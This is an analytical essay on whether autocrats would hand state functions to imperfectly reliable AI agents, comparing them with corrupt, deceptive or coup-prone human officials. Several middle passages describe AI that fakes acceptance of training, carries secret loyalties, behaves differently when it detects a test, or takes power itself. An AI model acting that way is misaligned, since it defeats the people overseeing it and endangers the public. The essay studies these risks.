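# Would autocrats replace unreliable officials with imperfectly reliable AI agents?

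## What choice does the ruler face?

An autocrat is a person or small group that holds power and that free elections cannot remove. Autocrats gain and keep power in very different ways, but all of them depend on other people. They need soldiers who will turn up and be willing to shoot, police who will make arrests, tax collectors who will bring in money, and administrators who will keep the ports and power stations running. In a party-run state such as China, an official or officer who carries out the ruler's orders is usually called a "cadre". Each soldier or official wants things the ruler does not care about, such as a bigger house, a job for a nephew, or a year without having to fire on a crowd, and each knows things the ruler does not.

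The armed forces are the clearest case. Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled Libya until rebels toppled him in 2011, owned a golden gun, but *How Tyrants Fall* points out that it was of little use to him because no dictator wins a shootout once soldiers have stormed the palace. A dictator has to keep the soldiers on his side before they turn against him.

Rulers might be able to replace some of these people with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that they would do so. He writes that autocracies today can only be as repressive as the humans who carry out their orders will allow, and that an autocracy run with AI would have no such limit. Others expect rulers to hold back because nobody can yet guarantee that AI will obey.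 This view, the restraint argument, depends on an assumption about what rulers demand from those who serve them.

### Principals, agents and agency loss

Economists and political scientists study delegation with principal–agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has their own interests and knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies the theory to public administration. Its core assumptions include that the agent's actions affect what the principal gets, and that the principal cannot watch those actions directly and has to judge by results.

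Suppose a ruler (the principal) orders a provincial governor (the agent) to collect 100 million in tax. The governor collects the full sum, keeps 15 million and reports a bad harvest, and the ruler has no independent record of the harvest. The 15 million is an agency loss, meaning a loss to the principal because the agent did not do what the principal wanted.

This theft is a routine failure, a term that also covers shirking and false reporting. Routine failures harm the ruler without threatening the ruler's hold on power, so rulers can tolerate many of them. Defection means refusing the ruler at a decisive moment or joining an attempt to remove the ruler, and a single defection at the wrong time may end the ruler's hold on power. For example, if crowds fill the capital and the ruler orders the governor to send troops, the governor defects by keeping them in barracks to see who wins.

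A ruler could replace the governor with an AI agent that reads the tax records, issues the demands and freezes the accounts of firms that do not pay. The agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the person directing it intends. If it is told to raise revenue, it might freeze the accounts of every firm that could conceivably pay late, meeting its target but stopping trade in the province.

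AI agents and human officials depart from a ruler's orders for different reasons. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), people bring their own values to any task, so a conflict of values is inherent in human delegation. An AI agent has no inherent values, and the conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. This is partly good news for a ruler, because an AI agent has no relatives to favor. But a ruler is familiar with officials' motives and knows to look for signs of corruption, such as a new villa, while an error in a specification leaves no such sign. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that the usual ways of monitoring an agent might fail when the agent works at unprecedented speed and scale.

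The company that trains an AI agent also gives it dispositions, including a tendency to refuse some orders. If a model built abroad declines to draw up a list of dissidents, its makers may count that as a success, but for the ruler who gave the order it is misalignment, and a refusal at a decisive moment would amount to defection.

### The restraint argument and its missing premise

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) contains one of the bluntest versions of the restraint argument: authoritarian regimes will soon discover that autonomous AI is "unpredictable, unalignable, and unsanctionable". A milder version concerns China alone. In The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion*, the suggestion is that the Communist Party's instinct for conformity and cautious, gradual change could get in the way of its own ambitions for AI. Reduced to its steps, the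 general argument is short:

1. A ruler needs agents who obey.
2. Nobody can yet make AI dependably obedient.
3. Therefore rulers will not hand AI power over the state.

Rulers need obedient agents, and nobody has found a way to make officials dependably obedient, yet every autocracy has given its officials power. The lack of a way to make AI dependably obedient therefore doesn't show that autocrats would refuse to give it power.

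The argument works only if rulers hold AI to an absolute standard, a premise its supporters rarely state. A ruler with an absolute standard rejects any agent whose obedience falls below a fixed level, no matter who else is available. Under a comparative standard, the ruler asks whether the AI agent would serve better than the current official. An AI agent that loses 5 million of the province's tax fails an absolute standard of zero loss, but it compares well with a governor who steals 15 million, provided that it is no more likely to defect and would do no more damage if it did.

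A defender of the argument could reply that rulers put up with disloyal officials only because they never had anyone else. That is probably true, but it concedes that rulers judge officials against the available alternatives.

A better reply concerns the size of the loss. Some deposed rulers go into exile, and a few come back. If a defection by AI would leave the ruler with nothing and no way back, and such a defection is not extremely unlikely, then a ruler who carefully compares AI agents with officials might still refuse to make the switch. From outside, this ruler would look just like one with an absolute standard. This form of the restraint argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends on estimates of how likely AI is to defect and how bad that would be, and evidence can move those estimates in either direction.

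Another weak point in the argument is that its second premise describes the technology, while rulers act on what they believe about it. A ruler who wrongly thinks that the engineers have solved the problem will not hold back from replacing officials with AI agents.

Public statements do not reveal which standard rulers use. At the White House in September 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In November he again called for cooperation on safety, while President Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The phrase "under human control" does not specify how much disobedience is too much. The Chinese Communist Party also insists on control over its army and cadres, but still employs them.

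### The case that AI frees the ruler

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest account of what a ruler might gain from replacing officials with AI. "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," they write. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, which spreads some power through society. A ruler has to win and keep the allegiance of human officers. With sufficiently advanced AI, developers could build a workforce that is "singularly loyal" to one person. A leader who took power with human help could then replace the helpers.

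*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need it if AI aligned with the dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over states even if no one suddenly seizes power, because AI gradually takes over the labour that now gives them that influence.

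One of the Forethought scenarios shows how this might happen with little deliberate planning. As tension with a rival power rises, the military buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers, in a hurry, train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots will therefore carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, including orders that could enable a coup.

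Davidson and colleagues attach conditions to these claims. The claims concern AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, systems that surpass top human experts at things like weapons development and strategic planning. They do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law as well. They also warn of secret loyalties, where an insider or a foreign adversary trains a system to serve them covertly while it appears to serve the institution. The report focuses mainly on people who want to seize power, but secret loyalties should alarm a sitting autocrat too. A ruler who replaces his colonels with AI depends on whoever built it, and the whole AI workforce might derive from a few compromised systems.

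The report also does not assume that anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Davidson and colleagues think the danger exists either way. If alignment works, someone can align the AI to themselves. If it fails unnoticed, someone may stage a coup with AI that only appears to be loyal, and the coup may succeed until the AI takes power for itself. They think only obvious misalignment makes such an attempt less likely. This is a much narrower restraint than the restraint argument implies, because it depends on the ruler seeing the problem in time.

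A loyal AI workforce depends on alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which the head of an AI company takes over. The scenario assumes that people can align AI to their goals, but the group says this "might very well be false".

### The case that misaligned AI weakens its owner

If the assumption is false, a ruler who relies on AI may be making a terrible mistake. The Center for AI Policy made this argument to American officials worried about China in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), but the reasoning applies whoever owns the AI.

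Companies correct their models mainly by having human reviewers reward good answers and discourage bad ones. The Center grants that this works fairly well while the models are less clever than the reviewers. Once a model is cleverer than the people training it, it may pretend to accept their guidance and then pursue its own goals after release. A system told to hack the enemy's servers may hack its owner's instead, if that is the easiest way to seize control of its own rewards, and one told to design a biological weapon may release a plague in its owner's country. The Center therefore calls misaligned AI of this power "a curse that makes the people who invent it less powerful", and concludes that an owner must be "very confident" of pointing such AI in the right direction before it is worth having.

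The absolute standard is explicit here, but the missile comparison does not support it very well. Armies buy missiles knowing that some will fail, and they accept the failures if the weapon is still better than the alternative. They would reject a missile that regularly destroyed its launch crew, and the Center does seem to believe that misaligned AI is like that. If so, the comparative standard leads to the same answer and the absolute one is unnecessary.

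The Center's most serious warnings also concern AI that is more capable than its trainers. They give a ruler much less reason to refuse a weaker system for assessing tax or reading petitions. A ruler could start with those tasks and hand over more as confidence grew, without ever having to decide all at once whether to trust AI with the state.

### Dictators as an alignment problem

*Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d’État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, a parody on LessWrong (an online forum where many AI safety researchers post), applies this kind of pessimism to human subordinates. It copies the structure of *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a January 2024 report about AI systems capable of large-scale scientific research. The parody instead considers countries whose population is at least a thousand times Dunbar's number,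 or roughly 150,000 people. Dunbar's number is an estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain.

| Step | The report on AI | The parody |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Speed up science on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Run specialised industries and field armies of thousands |
| What the task takes | Systems that pursue goals past new obstacles | Subsystems of the state that act to achieve outcomes |
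| The means of control | Training on behaviour, which does not pin down a system's final goals | Fear and suppression, which do not pin down loyalty |
| The predicted result | AI escapes and pursues its own goals | Rebellion and coup d'état |

History is full of dictatorships and absolute monarchies, but the parody implies that we should find few or none in the modern, medieval or ancient world. So, at least with human officials, a ruler who cannot secure precise loyalty does not necessarily fall, and some have run empires without it.

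This is a fair criticism of the restraint argument, which makes a similar jump. But the joke exaggerates how safe dictators are. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. When one dictator overthrows another, dictatorship survives, but the deposed ruler still loses power.

The analogy also fails in ways that matter to a ruler. Human subordinates are about as able as the ruler they serve, and they find it hard to conspire because anyone they approach may inform on them. Many AI agents may be copies of one model, so they could fail at the same time for the same reason (correlated failure) without having to recruit each other. Officers who stage a coup still want the country's people to survive, whereas the AI report predicts catastrophe. Rulers also have thousands of years of experience with disloyal generals and very little with AI agents.

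AI agents have some advantages over human officials. A ruler's engineers can run an agent through thousands of staged crises before giving it a post, and can retrain or delete it afterwards, which nobody can do with a general. It is unclear how much such tests reveal, particularly if a system can tell that it is being tested. The parody does not account for these differences, so it shows that a ruler can survive imperfect loyalty from human subordinates but leaves open whether the same holds for AI.

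### What the ruler has to compare

A ruler choosing between an official and an AI agent has to consider more than obedience, because an agent can obey perfectly and still serve badly. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes this problem for systems that predict who is a threat. A low threshold leads the state to punish harmless people, who may turn against it, while a high threshold leads it to miss real enemies. Human informers make both mistakes too, so the ruler needs to know whether the informers or the AI system would make fewer of them, and at what cost.

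The ruler also has to consider the chance of defection, the damage it would do, whether there would be any warning, and how hard the choice would be to reverse. A ruler can replace a bad governor with another governor. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* notes that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs make it harder for a government to take the task back.

An AI agent might be much less likely than an official to steal but make recovery much harder, and the balance may differ between a tax office and a palace guard. The question for each task is therefore how much better than the human official an AI agent must be, and in which of these respects, before the ruler prefers it.

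## How unreliable are human officials in autocracies?

A ruler needs to know how unreliable officials are to judge how much better an AI agent would have to be. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) lists the usual complaints about a dictator's subordinates, who "will probably shirk, steal, lie, leak, or conspire against him". Researchers measure these failures in very different ways, some much better than others, so combining them into one rate of unreliability would make no sense. This section covers each one separately.

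### Theft and indiscipline

The largest body of figures comes from China, where the Communist Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates party members and works alongside a state counterpart, the National Commission of Supervision. Discipline and supervision bodies across the country opened 1.012 million cases in 2025, a record according to *China Reports Record 1 Million Corruption Cases in 2025* (Chinascope, 2026). *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed* (Cao, 2026) reports that they punished 983,000 people that year, up from 889,000 in 2024. They also placed 115 officials of provincial or ministerial rank or above under investigation, 42 more than in 2024.

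Only part of what headlines tend to call corruption is theft. *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work* (Yang, 2026) summarises the commission's work report, which lists 150,000 cases of "hedonism and extravagance", the party's term for living too well on the job, and 141,000 of "formalism and bureaucratism", its term for doing the job only for show. In more serious cases, investigators detained 47,000 people, and 26,000 turned themselves in.

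The inspectors misbehave as well, so a ruler needs someone to monitor them too. In 2025, China's discipline bodies filed cases against 4,119 of their own cadres, penalised 3,763 and passed 234 to judicial organs, according to *China's disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025* (Yang, 2026). Four of those penalised held provincial or ministerial rank.

The rate implied by the 983,000 figure depends on the denominator. It is about 1% of the party's membership, which China Daily (2026) puts at around 100 million. The commentary *They can't scrape the poison off fast enough* instead divides by some 7 million officials and gets 14%. Both rates fall sharply if we count only the people whom prosecutors charged with duty-related crimes such as bribery, of whom there were 29,000 in 2025 according to Xinhua's *China steps up judicial efforts to fight corruption* (2026).

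| People counted in 2025 | Per 100 million party members | Per 7 million civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| 983,000 punished | 1% | 14% |
| 29,000 prosecuted for duty-related crime | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The highest of these rates is nearly 500 times the lowest, and all four describe the same country in the same year.

Both percentages use the wrong denominator. Many of the 100 million party members hold no office and have nothing to steal, so 1% is probably too low for people with real power. The 14% is too high because the 7 million counts only civil servants, as of 2016, while the people punished include village cadres, who are not civil servants. Chinascope puts the number of people punished since Xi Jinping took office in late 2012 at more than 7.2 million, slightly more than the whole civil service in the 2016 count. Repeat offenders and staff turnover might explain some of this, but the most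 likely explanation is that the discipline bodies cover a much larger group than the civil service. The commentary's guess that at least half of all cadres have received some punishment in the past decade has the same problem.

Many of the penalties are also mild. The party sorts its responses into four grades, from a critical talk up to criminal proceedings. Of the roughly 13,900 discipline officials whom the bodies dealt with under this scheme in 2025, 9,937 were in the lowest grade and 282 in the highest. If the rest of the party is similar, the typical offence is a minor one, such as attending a banquet that the rules prohibit.

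How much officials steal matters more to the ruler than how many of them steal, but the public figures cover only money that the state recovered. The work report gives 77.63 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in recovered funds and assets returned to the public in 2025. Nobody knows what share of the losses this represents.

A deeper problem is that punishments reflect the effort and aims of those who impose them. Investigations of the most senior officials rose by 58% in a single year, and it is hard to believe that China's ministers and governors became that much more corrupt in twelve months. Some cases are also very old. China Daily mentions a fugitive who fled abroad in 1996 and later gave himself up. The rules have changed too. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whose work the commentary cites, has shown that the party expanded its disciplinary code, which gave inspectors more discretion.

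Politics may also affect who is punished. Chinascope cites critics who argue that the campaign has failed to eradicate corruption and has mainly consolidated Xi's position. Semafor's *China's record corruption crackdown* (2025) reports similar concerns about the campaign, which has targeted military figures as well as civilians. If the critics are right, some of the people punished were no more corrupt than their peers, and some corrupt officials with good connections are missing from the figures. The true rate of misconduct could therefore be well above or well below the rate of punishment, although the evidence on what officials hide suggests that it is above.

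### False reporting

Some of that evidence comes from a leaked email archive, published in December 2014, of the propaganda department in one Chinese prefecture, the level of government between the province and the county. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) used the archive to compare what the department knew with what it told its superiors.

Part of the department's job was to monitor complaints citizens posted online. It wrote regular reports on them, sent some to the provincial authorities and kept others inside the prefecture. After removing exact duplicates, Pan and Chen had 1,412 complaints for January to November 2014. The department had passed 590 of these up to the province. Pan and Chen coded by hand whether each complaint accused the government of wrongdoing and, if so, which level.

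The department sent the province 17 of the 78 complaints that accused the prefecture itself, or 22%, compared with 43% of all the others. (The article's text has 31% instead of 22%, which does not match its own counts.) Pan and Chen controlled for several differences that could innocently explain the gap, including how many people a complaint affected, how negative it was, whether it rested on personal experience and whether it needed provincial action. An accusation against the prefecture still lowered a complaint's chance of reaching the province by 21 percentage points.

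The department also seems to have protected its leaders' friends. It reported 38% of the complaints about wrongdoing in the six counties where at least two of its top leaders had been born or had worked, and 50% of those about the prefecture's other six counties. This result is weaker because, with the controls included, it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

Two of the complaints show how the filter worked. In one county, citizens accused a police chief of torturing suspects into confessing, and the department told the province. In another, they accused the city management police of beating people for amusement outside a building where officials were holding a provincial conference on social stability, and the department did not report the complaint to the province.

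The department mostly left complaints out of its reports, so it didn't need to forge anything. Most of the complaints stayed online because they were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Pan and Chen attribute the omissions to career incentives. The head of a prefecture's propaganda department depends on the prefecture's leaders for promotion, and they depend on the province for theirs. He therefore works for the people he monitors. Leaving complaints out is safer for him than falsifying reports, because the reports he does send up are true.

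Provincial officials could have read the websites themselves, but that takes time. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding the strikes in three years of related posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, would take 2,080 hours, or about a year for one full-time official. This kind of concealment depends partly on superiors being too busy to look. AI could probably reduce it more easily than any other human failure, and without being given much power.

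The study covers only eleven months in one prefecture. Pan and Chen did not see phone calls, meetings or messages through other departments, so the province may have learned of some scandals in another way. The complaints are also only accusations. But the prefecture does not look unusual, since 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures had the same arrangement of career incentives in 2014. By December 2016, Xi's campaign had not implicated any prefecture-level official in the prefecture they studied, including those whom citizens had accused of corruption, so a ruler relying on the punishment figures would have counted its leadership as clean.

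Concealment can do far more harm than an embarrassing scandal. Pan and Chen cite Kung and Chen's (2011) study of the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. Provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain procurement figures, and death rates rose as a result.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite images of the earth at night. Economic growth generally brings more light, and a finance ministry cannot easily fake what a satellite records. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used a Freedom House index to measure how democratic each one was.

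The quantity of interest is an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when night-time light rises by 1%. If every government reported honestly, and if light tracked the economy equally well everywhere, the elasticity should not depend on the type of regime. Martinez found that it was larger in autocracies. The same growth in light came with more growth on paper, and differences in economic structure or level of development did not explain the gap. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%:

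reported growth ≈ 1.35 × true growth

A true growth rate of 2% is thus reported as 2.7%. The gap is small in any one year but compounds, so after twenty years the reported economy would be almost 15% larger than the real one.

Faulty instruments would not easily explain the pattern of exaggeration. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), reports a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (*Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*), Martinez adds that autocracies inflate figures for public investment and government consumption but leave trade figures alone, since other countries can check them.

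The 35% concerns figures that governments publish, and a ruler may know the true ones. A minister who inflates growth on the ruler's orders is obeying, so there is no agency loss. But if provincial officials inflate their own results and the statistics office adds them up, the ruler is misled too. Martinez's method cannot separate these cases, so his estimate is roughly an upper bound on how far national growth figures mislead the ruler, and the true amount may be much smaller.

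Rulers also cause some of the lying by punishing officials for unwelcome results. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results. Their successors therefore had a strong reason to report a larger population.

### Shirking and refusal

Shirking is harder to measure than false reporting because it may leave no written evidence. A policeman who takes the long way to a demonstration, for example, does not record it. No count of shirking is as good as the two studies of false reporting. The closest is China's 141,000 cases of formalism and bureaucratism, but that category is broad enough to include almost anything an inspector dislikes about how an office works.

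*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026, Journal of Democracy) argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but does not solve the problem of unreliable officials, because "seeing is not enforcing". Regimes still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. A camera can pick out a protest organiser in a crowd, but somebody still has to make the arrest.

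Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects more from surveillance. Bureaucrats have long quietly checked power by working slowly, leaking or refusing to cooperate, and she warns that autocrats will use AI to find and remove them unless democracies build new legal protections. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argue that closer tracking could deter foot-dragging. For instance, an AI system could flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own.

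These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different officials. Surveillance probably helps a ruler most against routine failure and least when defection would end the regime. If a clerk delays a file, timestamps show the delay and the ruler can dismiss him the next day. If an armed unit refuses to leave its barracks, the ruler may see the disobedience and still need another armed unit to act against it.

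Romania in December 1989 is one of the best-documented examples of unreliable officials in an autocracy. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* describes how riots broke out in Timişoara after nearly a decade of severe shortages. The dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him and demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers executed him and his wife.

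The army had been using force until then. A test of its loyalty at the start of that week would have shown that it obeyed, but by the end of the week the result would no longer have predicted its behavior, because the situation had changed. Soldiers who might fire on a riot in one town now had to decide whether to fire on a country that was abandoning its ruler.

In a crisis, soldiers' obedience can fail everywhere at once, because they hear the same news, have relatives in the same crowds and watch each other to see which way things are going. Correlated failure is also a serious worry with many copies of one AI model, although with soldiers a ruler may at least notice the mood turning beforehand.

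The Romanian case doesn't show how often soldiers refuse orders to fire on civilians. Refusals that bring down a government become famous, but many more soldiers have obeyed, and some have refused only for another unit to take over. Calculating a usable rate would require a list of every such order, including those that officers never wrote down.

### Overthrow

Coups are easier to count because a change of ruler is hard to hide. Svolik looked at all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He could establish clearly what had happened in 303 cases.

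| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The two-thirds figure covers only the 303, which exclude everyone who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. People often mistake it for the share of all dictators removed by coups. That share is much lower, roughly one third according to a 2016 study by Frantz and Stein that *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites, though coups are still the most common way out. People also overlook that Svolik's "coup" is broader than the everyday word. It covers removal by any insider, with or without soldiers, and includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in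 1964.

Even the correct figure is only insiders' share of the falls, so a ruler can't infer from it how likely betrayal is. Suppose that out of 100 autocrats, three fall over the next ten years, two of them to insiders. Insiders account for two thirds of the falls, but the risk of betrayal is about 0.2% a year. If thirty fall, twenty of them to insiders, the share is the same but the risk is about ten times as high. Svolik's count supports his view that insiders are usually more dangerous to autocrats than the public is, but a comparison of officials with AI agents also requires the yearly risk of betrayal.

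The risk of being overthrown by insiders varies enormously between rulers. Svolik distinguishes autocrats whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them from "established" autocrats, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. Inner circles did not remove Stalin, Saddam Hussein or Gaddafi. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam and an uprising toppled Gaddafi. If only the danger of a coup matters, a new ruler surrounded by ambitious generals has much more to gain from replacing them with AI agents than an established ruler does.

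Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count both failed and successful coup attempts. They define an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier datasets and rejected about two thirds, many because nobody had made an open attempt or because the event was a rebellion or a protest. Their final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

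So plotters who moved openly had about an even chance. Officers choose their moment and presumably move when they expect to win, so a ruler should not read too much into that rate. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that the security services broke up in advance, with good reason, since governments invent plots to justify repression. As a result, their count of 457 understates how often insiders planned to defect. But it also includes coups against elected governments, which makes it too large for a question about autocracies.

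Coups have also become rarer. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives a later total from the same dataset of 245 removals between 1950 and 2024. Subtracting the 227 up to 2010 leaves a little over one successful coup a year since then, compared with nearly four a year before, though this estimate is rough because the data have changed. Attempts have continued, including one in Niger on 29 August 2026, according to Powell and Thyne's online dataset, which they say they will soon revise substantially.

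The table summarizes human officials' record by type of failure. Its rows use different units, which will complicate any comparison with AI agents, because researchers usually measure AI misconduct per task.

| Failure | Best estimate | Weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and indiscipline | China punished 983,000 people in 2025: 1% of party members, or 14% on a count of civil servants that is too narrow | Reflects enforcement and politics; includes mild offences and misses hidden ones |
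| Misconduct by monitors | China's discipline bodies penalised 3,763 of their own staff in 2025 | A count without a rate |
| Hiding bad news from superiors | 22% of complaints against a prefecture reached the province, compared with 43% of others (Pan and Chen) | One prefecture, one channel and only 78 complaints against it |
| Inflated statistics | Autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35% (Martinez) | Concerns published figures, which the ruler may have ordered |
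| Shirking | No good rate; 141,000 Chinese cases of formalism and bureaucratism in 2025 | An elastic category, and most shirking leaves no record |
| Refusal to use force | No rate; Romania's army in 1989 is a clear case | Refusals that topple rulers get most of the attention |
| Overthrow by insiders | 205 of 303 nonconstitutional exits, 1946–2008 (Svolik) | A share of falls, not a yearly risk |
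| Coup attempts | 457 from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded (Powell and Thyne) | Includes elected governments and omits plots stopped early |

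## What do rulers give up to protect themselves from betrayal?

Rulers hire weaker officials, pay for extra guards and hold back their own armies to make coups less likely. Political scientists call this coup-proofing, which Quinlivan (1999) defines in *Coup-Proofing* as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military ...". Rulers make these sacrifices every year, even though most years would have passed without a coup anyway.

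A later version of Powell and Thyne's dataset lists 491 coup attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country in one year), or about 4% a year. Roughly half of attempts succeed, so the average government has had about a 2% chance of falling to a coup in any given year. That figure includes democracies, and the risk in some autocracies has been far higher. Even at 2% a year, a ruler who hoped to govern for twenty years would have about a one in three chance of losing power to a coup.

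### Why a ruler might want a mediocre official

The best-known model of the loyalty–competence trade-off is Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Viziers were senior ministers in Muslim empires, but here the term means any close subordinate. The ruler first chooses how competent a vizier to hire. An enemy then appears, either strong or weak. The vizier judges the enemy's strength, more accurately if he is competent, and decides whether to defend the ruler or betray him.

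An example with invented numbers shows why a vizier's good judgement can be dangerous to the ruler. Suppose strong and weak enemies are equally common. A plot that the vizier joins succeeds 90% of the time if the enemy is strong and 10% if the enemy is weak. A successful traitor gets a reward worth 10, and a failed one dies and gets nothing. A loyal vizier keeps a post worth 6, and for simplicity, every plot fails if he is loyal.

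A dull vizier cannot tell a strong enemy from a weak one, so he gives any plot an even chance of success. He expects 5 from betrayal, which is less than his post is worth, so he always stays loyal. An able vizier recognises a strong enemy, expects 9 from joining him, and changes sides. A ruler with an able vizier therefore loses power 45% of the time. The ruler would have to make the post worth more than 9 to keep the able vizier loyal, but only more than 5 to keep the dull one.

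*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) describes a more passive form of betrayal in the same model, in which a vizier can see that the enemy is weak but does nothing about him. It also explains why the ruler doesn't hire a complete fool, who would waste resources on a weak enemy because he couldn't recognise the weakness.

Small changes to the example reverse the ruler's choice. If even a strong enemy would succeed only half the time, betrayal is never worth more than 5, and an able vizier is as safe as a dull one. This fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to sacrifice competence. A ruler who can pay more than 9 can also safely hire an able vizier. And if four enemies in five are strong, the average plot is worth 7.4, so the dull vizier always betrays the ruler, while the able one stays loyal against weak enemies.

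McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in this model is unrelated to the vizier's ability to defeat the enemy. If a less competent vizier is more likely to lose, a ruler who hires one to save on pay also risks losing the state. Sonin himself called the model a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), and said such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often impractical for precise estimates.

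*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) instead models loyalty as a subordinate's choice, which depends on how well he could do without the ruler. An able finance minister can hope that the next government will need him too, so he has less reason to protect the current one.

In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel used data on all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983, a period mostly under military rule. Officers who had performed poorly early in their careers were more likely to join the secret police. They had little hope of promotion and faced discharge, and this burdensome work gave them a way to save their careers. The regime did not have to seek them out because they had the strongest reasons to volunteer. The study covers who joined,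 so it does not measure how much the regime lost by relying on them.

### Is a stronger army always a greater danger?

The traditional view, which McMahon and Slantchev call the guardianship dilemma, is that any army strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to overthrow him. They argue that this view ignores what happens after a coup, when the general has to face the enemy that the army was built to fight.

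In their model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general then decides whether to stage a coup. Finally a threat arrives from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion, and the general has to defeat it if he is still in command. An army of strength *s* beats an opponent of strength *t* with probability *s*/(*s* + *t*), where *s* is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, and a coup costs him *c*. He stages one if

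*s*/(*s* + *t*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − *b*] > *c*

The first fraction is his chance of defeating the outside threat. The bracket is what he gains by attempting a coup, provided that he can defeat the threat. For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30. With those values, a general who commands an army of strength 4 faces this choice:

| | Weak threat (*t* = 1) | Strong threat (*t* = 4) |
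|---|---|---|
| Chance of defeating the threat | 80% | 50% |
| Value of staying loyal | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Value of a coup | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| What the general does | Stages a coup | Stays loyal |

The army is the same in both columns, but the strong threat keeps it loyal. In practice, a threat doesn't always prevent a coup. Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, which it still had to fight afterward. McMahon and Slantchev mention the case to show that the enemy outlasts the coup.

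If the ruler knows how large the threat is, he can always prevent a coup in this model by keeping the army small enough. Against a threat of 1, the best army for the money has a strength of 3 and wins 75% of the time, but its general would stage a coup. To prevent this, the ruler has to cut the army's strength to about 2.2, which lowers the chance of winning to 69%.

The main danger arises when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler builds an army of strength 4 and the threat turns out to be only 1, the general has an 80% chance of overthrowing him. If he limits the army to 2.2 to protect himself and the threat turns out to be 4, the army has a 35% chance of winning, compared with 50% for a properly equipped one.

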